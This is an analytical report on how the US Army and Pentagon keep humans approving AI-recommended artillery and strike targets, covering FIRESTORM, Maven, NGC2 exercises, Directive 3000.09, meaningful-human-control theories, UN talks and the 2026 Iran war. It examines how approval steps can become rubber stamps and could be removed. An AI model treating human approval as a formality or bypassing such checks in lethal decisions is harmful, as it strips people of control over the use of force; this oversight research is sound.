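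Army leaders hoped to go further and reach 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour. Probasco attributes these decisions to firing units, while Army Times describes a commander processing them. The difference matters because one person making all 1,000 would have less than four seconds for each decision, while 50 people sharing them would have about three minutes for each. The total includes decisions to dismiss a target, so meeting the goal would not mean 1,000 strikes an hour. Software that produced many false detections would also raise the total, since dismissing each one would count as a decision. Neither source reports that the corps had met the goal.

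Recommending a weapon is a further step. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, was the first director of Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the system. He predicted that the military would take five years to feel comfortable using AI in battle to recommend the best weapon or the order in which to attack targets (Manson, 2024, *AI Targeting, Used in U.S. Airstrikes, Is Just The Beginning*). FIRESTORM had already recommended weapons at Yuma in 2020, but on a test range and against mock-ups.

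The corps was still running Scarlet Dragon in December 2025. The U.S. Department of War's *Scarlet Dragon Links Military, Industry to Test Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* describes rocket launcher crews driving off transport aircraft and receiving target data through Maven. It quotes a platoon leader on how quickly the data reached the launcher, but it does not identify who chose or approved the targets. By 2026, Maven was in use in every US combatant command and in operations against Iran, as Manson said in Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*.

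### Next Generation Command and Control

With its Next Generation Command and Control programme (NGC2), the Army aims to replace separate systems for intelligence, artillery and logistics with applications that share the same data. The 4th Infantry Division in Colorado and the 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii have been testing prototypes.

Breaking Defense's *In NGC2 first, Army uses beta artillery data tool in howitzer strike* (2025) describes the process the 4th Division wanted to speed up. A strike cell of intelligence and artillery staff vets each target by hand and nominates it. The Joint Air-Ground Integration Cell manages the airspace and chooses the kind of weapon. If it chooses artillery, a fire control element picks the unit, and a fire direction cell passes the mission to the guns. People with different responsibilities can question the target or the weapon at each stage. Breaking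 Defense calls these stages "a lot of gates" when a target may soon drive away.

The division's first exercise, Ivy Sting 1, took place in September 2025. An observer on a hill identified the target and the division fired one howitzer, so nobody had to approve an AI-recommended target. But the crews had to trust unfamiliar software. Heininger (2025) writes in *‘It’s about lethal formations’* that the new artillery program arrived on a Sunday night, and that soldiers trained on it on Monday and used it in live fire that afternoon.

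AI recognition was added in Ivy Sting 2, in November. A drone sent video of the range to the cloud, where AI models scanned it for tanks. ASDNews' *How NGC2 Is Expanding the Battlefield Network at Ivy Sting 2* (2025), a vendor's account, describes the targets as enemy T-72s. Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, the division's commander, called them "hulks", old vehicles that the Army uses for target practice. In a press briefing transcribed in the U.S. Army's *Next Generation Command and Control* (2025), he said the software identified one as a tank, "which generates the fire mission".

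"Generates" could mean that the software prepared a mission for someone to approve or that it started the process of firing. Other answers in the same briefing suggest the first meaning. Greg Jaffe of the *New York Times* asked whether people still always had eyes on the target before the decision to fire. "Yep," Ellis replied. "Today we're still early on." He explained that the drone sent back video and the model helped search it. This is stronger evidence that someone looked at the object itself in an artillery mission than anything reported from Yuma.

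Ellis was less clear about how closely people looked. He said that the software passed some cases to a human "to decide on", while in others it was highly confident that it had found a tank, and a human then looked at the result. He may have meant that people made a full judgment in both cases, or that they decided the doubtful cases and gave the confident ones a lighter check. Breaking Defense's *‘That’s a tank’* (2025), which quotes the same remarks, leaves the second possibility open. A lighter check would be a weak safeguard when the software was confident but wrong.

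Ellis also expected the models to sort the video as the number of feeds grew, flagging what tired soldiers might miss. People could still look at every target before firing, but they would then see mainly what the software had selected.

The test was easy. There was one target, the division roughly knew where it was, and the team had spent a week training the models on the vehicles in that impact area. According to a later Breaking Defense report, the Army still hoped to be able to tell several targets apart. Because the test used hulks, a wrecked tank was the correct target at Ivy Sting 2, though in a battle an approver would often have to reject one. The test therefore left out a problem Magsig had raised after the 2021 experiment, when he warned that an algorithm could waste ammunition on targets that were already destroyed.

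Joseph Welch, the senior civilian in charge of NGC2, said at the same briefing that soldiers could quickly reject false targets because the software had already drawn their attention to them. He also called the actions that soldiers take on its recommendations "a form of reinforcement training". If the Army trains its models on those actions, approvers' decisions will also affect later recommendations, and a soldier who carelessly accepts a false target could lead the software to repeat the mistake. Welch did not say whether the models at Ivy Sting 2 learned this way.

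The Army's most direct statement about who approves AI-recommended targets is in *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* (Heininger, 2025). In the Ivy Sting series, AI models nominate targets, and "the commander" reviews the information and decides whether to order a fire mission. Heininger does not say which commander. It could be a division, artillery battalion or battery commander, and each would have a different staff and a different amount of time to decide.

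In May 2026 the division ran Ivy Mass, a much larger exercise with two brigades and a live opposing force. In *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale* (Bailey and Walker, 2026), Sgt. 1st Class Nicholas Kindel explains that a fire support officer sent missions to the guns. The officer used "all relevant targeting information" and could follow each mission from beginning to end. This is consistent with Heininger, since a fire support officer may act on a commander's guidance, as in a conventional mission, but it leaves open whether a commander looked at each target. Kindel was describing data from the devices of human forward observers. Ivy Mass made wider use of AI target recognition, but Bailey and Walker do not report how many missions began with it.

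The 25th Division's exercises provide less evidence about how people approve AI-recommended targets. According to Howell's *In the Pacific, 25th ID Soldiers lead Army's push* (2026), the fire mission demonstrated at Lightning Surge 2 in Hawaii in February 2026 began with a human forward observer. DVIDS's *Lightning Surge 2 25th Infantry Division* reports that an "AI mission system" then streamlined targeting data from several sensors, the artillery program took in the data, and the fire direction centre calculated how to fire. DVIDS's *Lightning Surge 2 DIVARTY TOC* adds that AI sorted the data to help the fire direction officer. In this mission, AI helped to handle a target that a soldier had found, but other missions may have started differently because the system used several sensors.

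Sgt. Maj. Kenneth Alexander, of the division's artillery, told Soldier Systems Daily that sending data from machine to machine removed "the element of human error" and left soldiers free to make decisions. Automatic transfer does prevent typing mistakes, but it also means fewer people handle the target's details on the way to the gun, as at Yuma. In a May 2025 test at Fort Bragg, a mission went through three programs before reaching a rocket launcher, which completed the drill without firing. The Army listed all three programs in its article on the test but did not mention an approver.

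### Project Convergence Capstones 5 and 6

Project Convergence continued under the name Capstone. At Capstone 5, at Fort Irwin, California, a small drone searched for targets on its own. According to its program lead, Mathew Wilson, the drone launched, flew to an area, searched it and sent back detections "without any further human interaction" (Lafontaine, 2025, *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS*).

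Sgt. Brian Ward, a squad leader, liked the system, "especially if you can choose which one to nominate and call for engagement." In his description, software finds objects and a soldier decides which to nominate as targets, whereas Heininger says the 4th Division's models nominate targets. Ward's version gives a person one more decision before anyone orders a strike. Because he said "if," it is unclear whether soldiers at Capstone 5 had that choice, and Lafontaine does not describe an engagement that followed from the drone's detections.

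Capstone 6 was a larger test of the 4th Division's system, held at Fort Irwin in July 2026. Gen. Christopher LaNeve, the Army's vice chief of staff, described the object of the test as "decision speed at the operational level, at scale" in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders*. Ellis later called the system "functional but not optimized", according to Army Times' *Army's new battlefield command system ready to scale*.

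Capstone 6 also used AI at an earlier stage of decision-making. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes COA-GPT, an experimental program that drafts and compares courses of action for planners. It is meant to cut planning from days or hours to seconds. COA-GPT does not approve targets, but it could influence the priorities that commanders set in advance and that someone later uses to judge a target. The Army did not say whether COA-GPT helped write target lists or attack guidance.

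### Descriptions and assurances

Officials often alternated between describing procedures and giving general assurances. Ellis described a procedure when telling Jaffe what people did before firing at Ivy Sting 2, as did Kindel when discussing the fire support officer. Heininger was also specific about the commander, but she presented this as an example of the Army maintaining its ethical standards and did not tie it to a particular shot.

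Other statements are too general to show what an approver did. Lt. Col. Dana Lafarier, an artillery battalion commander, said in September 2025 that the new tools "do not replace the Soldier". Magsig told the CSIS audience that Defense Department policy required a human decision-maker for lethal force, a stricter rule than the text of Directive 3000.09 sets. He also spoke of a human "on the loop", a term that does not usually mean that anyone's approval is required.

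Osborn (2026), writing for the defence website Warrior, quotes Lt. Col. Ruben Rangel of the 4th Division as saying that the commander gets "the rawest, most up-to-date data". Rangel does not say whether that includes the image behind each target. Osborn writes that going from identification to attack now takes milliseconds, but elsewhere in the article he says the time fell from minutes to seconds. No person could examine and approve a target in milliseconds, so that figure is plausible only for moving data between machines.

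The table sets out what is known about approval in each of the main experiments.

| Experiment | What the software proposed | Who approved | What is not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Convergence 2021 | Detected targets and, in FIRESTORM's case, weapons | Commanders, from pictures sent over the network | Which recommendations soldiers rejected, and their feedback on FIRESTORM |
| Scarlet Dragon, as Probasco described it in 2024 | Possible targets in satellite images | Analysts reviewed images, decision-makers chose targets, and the chain of command approved strikes | What the final approver saw, and how the cell of about 20 divided the work |
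| Capstone 5, 2025 | Objects found by a small drone | A squad leader spoke of choosing which to nominate | Whether soldiers had that choice, and who would have approved a strike |
| Ivy Sting 2, November 2025 | A tank in drone video | "The commander", after a person had looked at the target | Which commander, and how closely people checked confident detections |
| Lightning Surge 2, February 2026 | Sorted targeting data; an observer began the demonstrated mission | Probably the fire direction officer | Whether AI nominated any targets |
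| Ivy Mass, May 2026 | Target recognition and other decision aids | A fire support officer sent missions to the guns | How many missions began with AI, and whether a commander saw each target |
| Capstone 6, July 2026 | Draft plans from COA-GPT | Planners and commanders would choose among the plans | Who approved individual targets, and whether the drafts affected target priorities |

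## The Army's position that a person made each lethal decision

Army officers have defended the arrangement at Yuma by saying that software searched and calculated while people decided whether to fire. The main statements come from Coffman, Murray and the article Murray wrote with Hagner. Together they make a coherent case that the software only recommends, and that a person confirms the target is hostile before anyone fires. In their account, automatic data transfer removes delays, which gives commanders more time to decide, and good recommendations reduce mistakes. If all of this is true, an approver at Yuma had as much authority as a commander in a conventional mission, and better information.

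### What the officers promised

Coffman made the firmest promise. When a Breaking Defense reporter suggested that FIRESTORM might also fire the vehicles' guns, Coffman replied that this was "nowhere on the scope" and that the Army was committed to a human in the loop. His rule that a person must confirm a target as an enemy or a threat covered direct fire as well as artillery. Under this rule, the approver had to judge what the object was rather than just click.

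Speaking about Yuma at a 2021 conference on the law of future war, Murray said a human approved each computer-generated order before it could go to the guns, according to Breaking Defense's *Artificial Intelligence, Lawyers And Laws Of War*. In discussing tank gunners, he said of target-recognition software, "that algorithm just makes a recommendation", and left the trigger pull to "that kid behind the cannon". Artillery crews never see the target, so for artillery his argument depends on whoever approves the order.

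Murray's own position was that any "lethal effect against another human" needs a human "in that decision-making process". This is looser than Coffman's rule, because a commander who approves a target list in the morning is arguably part of the process that leads to a strike that afternoon. It also doesn't rule out automatic fire at drones. Directive 3000.09 contains no such requirement, although Breaking Defense called Murray's position official Defense Department policy. Murray said only that he thought it was "well within our current policies", which could be true even if policy allowed more.

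Murray and Hagner write that "always a person making the decision" is Army policy. Their footnote cites Paul Scharre's 2018 book on autonomous weapons, *Army of None*, not a regulation, though it may be meant for the first half of the sentence, about policy experts' concerns. Either way, the article cites no text where readers could check the policy's wording, its exceptions or who may change it. The statement by the general in charge is still good evidence of what the Army intended in 2020, and reporters at Yuma also described people approving the engagements.

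### Time and error

Murray and Hagner write that a traditional call for fire takes 10 to 20 minutes and FIRESTORM takes under 30 seconds. Some of the older process is relaying messages, retyping data and telephoning other units, none of which helps anyone judge the target. Suppose a rocket launcher will drive away in 15 minutes. If passing the data takes 12 minutes, the commander has three left to decide. If software passes it in 20 seconds, the commander has more than 14 and could send a drone for a second look.

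That is the best argument for treating speed as an aid to judgment, but neither Coffman nor Murray and Hagner quite make it. The 25th Division sergeant major came closest, years later, by saying that automatic transfer left soldiers free to make decisions. Murray and Hagner value AI for raising commanders' "decisionmaking pace" and expect forces that can fight at machine speed to have a decisive advantage. A commander who used the 14 minutes saved by the software for study would give up most of that advantage, so the Army has to choose between longer deliberation and earlier fire.

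The claim about error is most convincing for routine tasks such as passing on a grid reference, which a person can mishear or misunderstand over the telephone. Coffman also expected the shared digital map to help troops avoid friendly fire. He told Breaking Defense that soldiers normally have to check several systems and that each unit often sees only part of the battlefield. If the map is accurate, an approver who can see friendly positions next to the target is better able to stop a bad shot.

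### The 98.8 per cent claim

Murray also compared the software's accuracy with soldiers'. During the Cold War, tank gunners trained on flash cards of NATO and Warsaw Pact equipment, and the Army considered a young soldier ready for battle if he could tell friend from foe 80 per cent of the time. Murray said that algorithms on platforms in the Army's experiments "can get to about 98.8 percent accuracy". Breaking Defense's report does not name the algorithms or describe the test.

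The figures imply one mistake in about 83 attempts for the software and one in five for the soldier, but this comparison exaggerates the difference. The soldier's 80 per cent was a pass mark, which many gunners presumably exceeded, while "can get to" sounds like the software's best result. A fair test would give both the same images, conditions and time to answer.

A flash card also always shows a vehicle, whereas a drone over a desert mostly films empty ground. An approver cannot learn from a score on pictures of vehicles how often the software will report a tank where there is only a rock. Even a test that includes empty ground can mislead if it gives only overall accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct. Suppose a drone's video has 10,000 segments, of which 100 contain an enemy vehicle. A program that never reported a vehicle would be right about 99 per cent of them. Software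 that is right 98.8 per cent of the time on both kinds of segment would find about 99 of the vehicles but also report about 119 that were not there, so more than half of its reports would be false.

A single percentage also does not show how serious the mistakes are. Confusing two models of enemy tank may not matter, but mistaking a friendly tank for an enemy one could get its crew killed. The gunners in Murray's example were telling friend from foe, but he did not say whether the algorithms were doing the same.

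Unfamiliar objects are a further problem. Developers often test recognition software on the same kinds of images they used to train it, but in battle it will also encounter vehicles under nets, burnt-out hulls, farm machinery and decoys. The Department of Defense's 2012 directive listed decoys, spoofing and unanticipated situations among the causes of failure, and a score on familiar images is a poor guide to how the software will handle any of them. At Yuma, Coffman himself had called aided target recognition brittle. The XVIII Airborne Corps's figure of 44 per cent for software alone does not refute Murray, since the sensor, the task and probably the measure were different, but it shows how much such figures depend on the test.

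The 98.8 per cent figure also poses a problem for the Army's case for human approval. If the software is right 98.8 per cent of the time and the soldier only 80 per cent, a soldier who overrules it whenever the two disagree will make identification worse. The Army's best reply is that approving a target differs from taking the flash-card test. The approver may have video from a second sensor or know that a friendly patrol is nearby, and he must also decide whether the attack is lawful and worthwhile. The corps's test partly supports this, because analysts working with the software did better than either alone. The reply fails if the approver sees only the software's conclusion, because he then has no better basis for overruling it.

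### FIRESTORM under Directive 3000.09

Whether Directive 3000.09 covered FIRESTORM depends on what counts as part of the weapon. The directive's 2023 version relies on the Department of Defense dictionary's definition of "weapon system", which includes the related equipment, personnel and services that a weapon needs to be self-sufficient. A howitzer can fire without FIRESTORM, as it does whenever a human observer calls in a target, so FIRESTORM could count as separate decision-support software.

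The argument for including the software is that Prometheus and FIRESTORM identified and ranked targets at Yuma, tasks that a semi-autonomous weapon system may automate. Breaking Defense reported that FIRESTORM could also pass target data directly to the computers that control weapons, including the artillery's network.

The roof-mounted guns and their aiming software most clearly fit the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system, because the software is hard to treat as separate from the gun it aims and the gunner still chose whether to engage. The cannon is a closer case, because an operator approved FIRESTORM's recommendation before the cannon fired. The whole chain, from satellite to cannon, is best read as a semi-autonomous weapon system, although the Army could plausibly classify FIRESTORM alone as decision support.

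The Army does not appear to have said publicly which view it took. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the Defense Department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive to specific weapons. The directive has explicitly excluded systems that are not weapon systems since 2023. The 2012 version, in force at Yuma, did not state this exclusion but also applied only to weapon systems.

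Neither classification would have triggered the senior review, but the two differ in their more routine duties. The directive requires realistic testing against an adaptive enemy, trained operators and a legal review for a semi-autonomous weapon system. It requires none of these for decision-support software, though other rules may. Even under the stricter classification, the directive would not have required retesting when engineers rewrote the code each night, because its retesting rule applies only after a weapon's initial operational testing and FIRESTORM was still a laboratory project.

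The armed Gray Eagle drones fall more clearly within the directive. Under the 2012 rules, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed aircraft must not choose and attack new targets by itself if it loses communications. One Gray Eagle lost its link on 23 September, but nobody reported that it chose a new target.

Coffman acknowledged to C4ISRNET that the technology to remove the human already existed. On his account, the Army kept the approval step by choice rather than technical necessity. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* reports that the military already fields some weapons that can operate fully autonomously and are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. The 2023 directive allows this. It exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from senior review if it has no mode in which it is "intended" to function autonomously. A system that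 could send a fire order without human approval can therefore keep the exemption as long as nobody intends to use it that way. Coffman could fairly present the human step as a deliberate restraint, but the Army could also remove it with little new technology.

### The 2020 ethics principles

The Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, seven months before the demonstrations. When reporters asked Coffman how the Army was applying them, he said it was "an ethical based organization" and would not remove a human from life-or-death decisions.

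The principles cover more than that. The department must keep its AI:

- responsible, which means that personnel use appropriate judgment and care and remain responsible for what the AI does
- equitable, by taking deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias
- traceable, so that the relevant people understand the technology and how it works
- reliable, with defined uses and testing within those uses
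- governable, so that people can detect unintended consequences and switch off a system that misbehaves

None of the five principles requires a person to approve every strike. Coffman's answer fits the "responsible" principle well. It also partly covers "governable", since an operator who can reject a recommendation can stop a bad one. It does not address whether the operator understood why FIRESTORM had picked a particular gun or whether anyone had tested Prometheus on that kind of target, and keeping a person in the loop does not establish either. But Coffman was replying briefly at a press event, and the Army was running the experiment partly to gather data for reliability testing.

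Later evidence suggests that the principles have had an uneven effect on military projects. In 2021 the Pentagon issued a memo with six tenets for responsible AI, developed from the earlier principles. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects how they were following the tenets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that most had taken at least initial steps. But four of the ten officials said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continue to monitor the system after deployment. KJZZ does not name the projects, so the results may not describe the Army's targeting software. Alissa Czyz, who led the review, stressed that the tenets came in a memo and not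 a department instruction.

The principles have had more formal force since 2023, when the department wrote them into Directive 3000.09. The directive applies them to AI in semi-autonomous weapon systems, which gives the Army another reason to settle how it classifies software like FIRESTORM.

### "The current set-up" and "the loop"

Breaking Defense reported in 2020 that "the current set-up" required human approval of artillery targets. The phrase suggests that the Army might drop the requirement later, but the article does not quote Coffman as saying it, so the qualification may be the reporter's. The Army can reply that Coffman ruled out automatic firing in the same interview and spoke of a commitment, and that a later policy change would not alter who approved the shots at Yuma.

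That reply is sound for what happened in 2020, but the commitment looks less secure in 2026. In a June memorandum, President Trump told the Pentagon to update the directive to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by Senator Ruben Gallego's office. Gallego (2026) asked the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, how he would reduce the risks of any revision that curtailed human judgment over the use of force. The revised targeting doctrine goes further, anticipating that the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV.

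On 1 October 2026 Adam Telle, the acting Army secretary, ordered the service to speed up fielding of "autonomous fires" by fiscal year 2028, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The term could mean weapons that choose their own targets, or only driverless launchers that wait for a person's order. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg in June that the department's AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets", which describes the current set-up.

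In their article, Murray and Hagner accept that the debate over humans in or on the loop matters, but write that "we first need to prove that we can develop the loop". A critic could conclude that the Army built the chain for speed and put off deciding what the person in it should do. That order would matter because early design choices determine what an approver can check later. For example, a network built to carry coordinates, with little capacity for video, would limit what every approver could see.

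The Army's best answer is that nobody can study how people judge a system's recommendations until the system can deliver them. In 2020 the programs could not yet exchange map references without a soldier's help. The Army also cautiously kept a person in the chain while it worked on the technology. This answer is persuasive for Yuma but less so for the later experiments. By November 2025 the 4th Infantry Division had software that could find a tank in drone video and generate a fire mission, so the Army could have tested how well approvers judged the software's recommendations. No published account of the division's exercises reports such a test.

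## The position that an approval step is not enough for human control

Critics of the Army's position object that software may largely determine a decision before the approver sees it, so a person's approval is weak evidence of who controlled the attack. They can make this objection while accepting that a person approved every shot at Yuma. The argument applies to any chain in which a program nominates targets, including the later experiments with Maven and NGC2.

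### How software shapes a decision before anyone approves it

Suppose a drone films a valley with 30 vehicles in it. Recognition software marks six as rocket launchers, and an operator sees those six on a map. He can reject any of them, but nothing prompts him to consider the other 24. One may be a launcher the software missed. Another may be an ambulance parked so close to a target that an attack would be unlawful.

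The software has also labeled each of the six. An observer with binoculars has to decide what an object is, while the operator is told it is a "rocket launcher" and needs a reason to doubt that. If the software ranks the six, he will probably deal with them in that order, and a clear target at the bottom can drive away while he studies a doubtful one at the top. The software then pairs each launcher with a gun, and the operator is asked for a yes or a no instead of choosing whether to fire, wait, send a drone or leave the vehicle alone.

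Rejecting a recommended plan usually takes more effort than approving it. The operator has to find fault with the plan, perhaps justify the decision to a superior, and take the blame if the launcher escapes and fires.

The people who plan and order an attack remain responsible for it under the law of war, even when a system's recommendation influenced their decision. The anthropologist M. C. Elish (2019) used the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a system he barely controlled, as the front of a car absorbs a collision. On this view, a nominal approval can do harm because it draws attention away from the people who chose the training images and designed the screen.

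The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in a 2026 paper that short decision times and automation bias turn nominal supervision into "rubber-stamping". Its claim is about a human on the loop, who supervises a weapon that fires unless the human intervenes. The Army's approvers were in the loop, which is a safeguard because the weapon does not fire if an overloaded approver does nothing. But an approver who copes with overload by accepting everything loses that safeguard.

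In *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, Hehir (2026) describes how errors could pass through such a chain. In her example, a partly invented intelligence assessment feeds into a targeting recommendation, someone approves the recommendation within seconds, and nobody breaks a rule.

The size of the risk critics describe depends on how operators work in practice. An operator who opens the image each time and sometimes looks through footage the software did not flag keeps much of the influence that critics say he has lost. A high approval rate does not prove the critics right, since an operator who accepts 99 recommendations out of 100 may be careless or may have good software. Experiments on automation bias offer some evidence about which is more likely.

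### Three accounts of meaningful human control

Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons law, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the international debate in 2013. *Structuring Debate on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, its memorandum of that November, listed three elements of control over an individual attack. The first was information, including the context of the target area and why any specific object had been suggested as a target. The second was a positive action by a person to start the attack. The third was accountability for those who assess the information and carry out the attack. The critics' complaint concerns the first element, because an operator who knows only that the software reported a launcher does not know why it did.

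Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), looked for a standard that ordinary weapons could meet. They worried that a strict definition would condemn many weapons that armies had used for decades without controversy. They proposed three conditions:

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
- Operators have enough information to ensure that the action is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
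- Developers have designed and tested the weapon, and the operators have the training, to make effective control possible.

Under the third condition, human control depends partly on work done before the moment of approval. Even an attentive operator would lack control if nobody had found out under what conditions the software fails.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the Delft philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions for human control that apply to a whole system of people and machines, rather than only to the approval step. They derived these conditions from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people control an action when the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own.

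Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. If the commander would want to hold fire when a bus pulls up beside the launcher, the system should do so. Tracing requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one person involved in the system's design or use who can understand what it does and who understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

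This account is a weaker argument for having a person approve each attack than it might seem. A chain with an approver can still fail the tracking condition if the bus never appears on his screen, and a weapon could in principle meet both conditions without an approver.

### The three accounts applied to Yuma

The opening engagement on 23 September 2020 is the best case to test the arguments for this position. Prometheus identified a launcher in satellite images, an operator in Washington State forwarded the target, FIRESTORM recommended the cannon, and operators at Yuma approved the recommendation.

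| Condition | Public evidence from the engagement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36: information | Operators could open images, but no outlet reports whether they did | Unknown |
| Article 36: action | Operators approved the recommendation and a crew fired | Pass |
| Article 36: accountability | Nobody has published the approvers' rank, unit or authority | Unknown |
| Horowitz and Scharre: informed, conscious decision | The approval was deliberate, but its basis is not public | Conscious, but perhaps not informed |
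| Horowitz and Scharre: enough information on lawfulness | The targets were mock-ups on the Army's own range | Pass on the range, unknown for a battle |
| Horowitz and Scharre: design, testing and training | Engineers rewrote code nightly and had no quantified data on FIRESTORM's choices | Fail |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven: tracking | FIRESTORM weighed terrain, weapons, distance, other threats and flight paths; no account mentions civilians | Partial |
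| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven: tracing | Developers who understood the software were present, but the approvers are unidentified | Possible through the developers |

The engagement clearly meets only one condition, the positive action, which is also what the Army promised. Its clear failure, the lack of test results, is less damaging than it looks because FIRESTORM was a laboratory project, and an army has to try a prototype before it can have any. The failure would matter if a unit used the same software in war.

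Tracking is the hardest condition to judge. The chain responded to some facts a commander would care about, such as aircraft in the path of a shell. But the published descriptions give no reason to think that FIRESTORM would have changed its recommendation if a truck full of civilians had stopped beside the mock launcher. The chain would have responded only if a person had noticed the truck in a recent image, and the satellite photograph might already have been too old to show it.

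None of the three accounts requires one person to know everything. In a conventional mission, the fire direction officer cannot see the target either, but an observer can, and each is responsible for their own part. The operator in Washington State might have filled the observer's role at Yuma by examining what Prometheus had found. If he only passed on the message, nobody is known to have filled that role. The gunners in the armoured trucks are an easier case because they looked at the object through their own sights before firing.

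### The law on software that only recommends

Most of the legal debate has been about weapons that attack without approval. In *The Problem of Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Military Decision Support Systems* (2024), Ingvild Bode and Ishmael Bhila examine software that leaves the decision to a person. They argue that bias can enter through the training data, design choices and the way people use the output. A program trained on unrepresentative images may report some kinds of people or objects as threats too often, and the person who receives its list cannot see which entries result from this bias. ARI gives a simpler example of the same weakness: a model trained on overhead images of Houston would not perform well on images of Russia or Germany.

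International lawyers Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo follow the military's targeting cycle phase by phase in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (2025). Much of the paper is about precautions in attack. Under the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

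That duty falls on planners as well as on whoever gives the final order, and it takes work. If software shortens the planning and the staff treat its output as already verified, the approver may be the last person who could carry out the duty and the one with the least time for it. This does not make the software unlawful, and the software could help with verification by finding a second image or a conflicting report. But under Dorsey and Bo's argument, whether an approval is lawful depends on what people did in the earlier phases, which a record of the approval alone does not show.

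### What states decided in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, an expert group adopted by consensus a set of elements for a possible instrument. According to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, recorded at a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. When the group adopted its report, the United Nations recorded that Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements created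 no new legal obligations.

The review conference ended in the early hours of 21 November 2026. It gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026). It did not order negotiations on a binding treaty, although the UN Secretary-General had wanted one finished by the end of that year. *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (The News, 2026) reports that nearly 100 states wanted binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention works by consensus, so any one state could have blocked a stronger mandate. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding instrument was still possible.

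None of this appears to cover software that only recommends targets. *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), covered weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". The group revised the draft before adopting it, but the new mandate is still for autonomous weapons. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026), published after the conference, describes them as weapons that select and attack "without anyone having to approve the strike". A chain in which an operator approves each shot does not fit that description.

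One possible exception would be a chain like Yuma's with a working mode that skipped the approval. A state could argue that the draft covered it even if operators approved every shot, because the draft's coverage depended on what a weapon "can" do, while the Pentagon's exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on intended use. The draft did not settle this, and it left room to exclude certain types of system.

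The draft's safeguards suit recommendation software fairly well. The draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the Pentagon's preferred term, "judgement", with the campaigners' term, "control". It also asked states to reduce automation bias, train operators and provide understandable interfaces. But a state could follow all these safeguards for weapons that fire by themselves and not apply them to software whose recommendations a soldier accepts hundreds of times a day.

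Delegations knew that the choice of functions mattered. Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, records that in September 2025 they spent one day on the draft's revised opening section, which describes the weapons, and the next day took up the International Committee of the Red Cross's wording on "critical functions".

States discussed decision support separately in the UN's informal exchanges on military AI in June 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for those exchanges, covered AI used in decisions about whom to target, what force to use and how to weigh harm to civilians. Those uses include the Army's software, but informal exchanges do not produce rules.

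### Targeting in the 2026 war with Iran

After war began on 28 February 2026, the argument moved from test ranges to real strikes. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) cites multiple sources familiar with US operations who said that AI tools, including Anthropic's Claude, sifted data and flagged potential targets for commanders. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (The New Indian Express) reports that Adm. Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that AI helped his staff process large amounts of information and that people kept the final authority over what to attack and when. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators, "AI is not making lethal decisions."

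Together, these statements establish that software helped produce candidate targets and that officials say people chose among them. It is not public how long an approver had for each target, what was on the screen or how often anyone refused. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, relaying a Bloomberg investigation, says that Maven reduced to minutes much of the target-list work that could once take staff hours.

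On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. Iranian state media reported that at least 168 children were killed.

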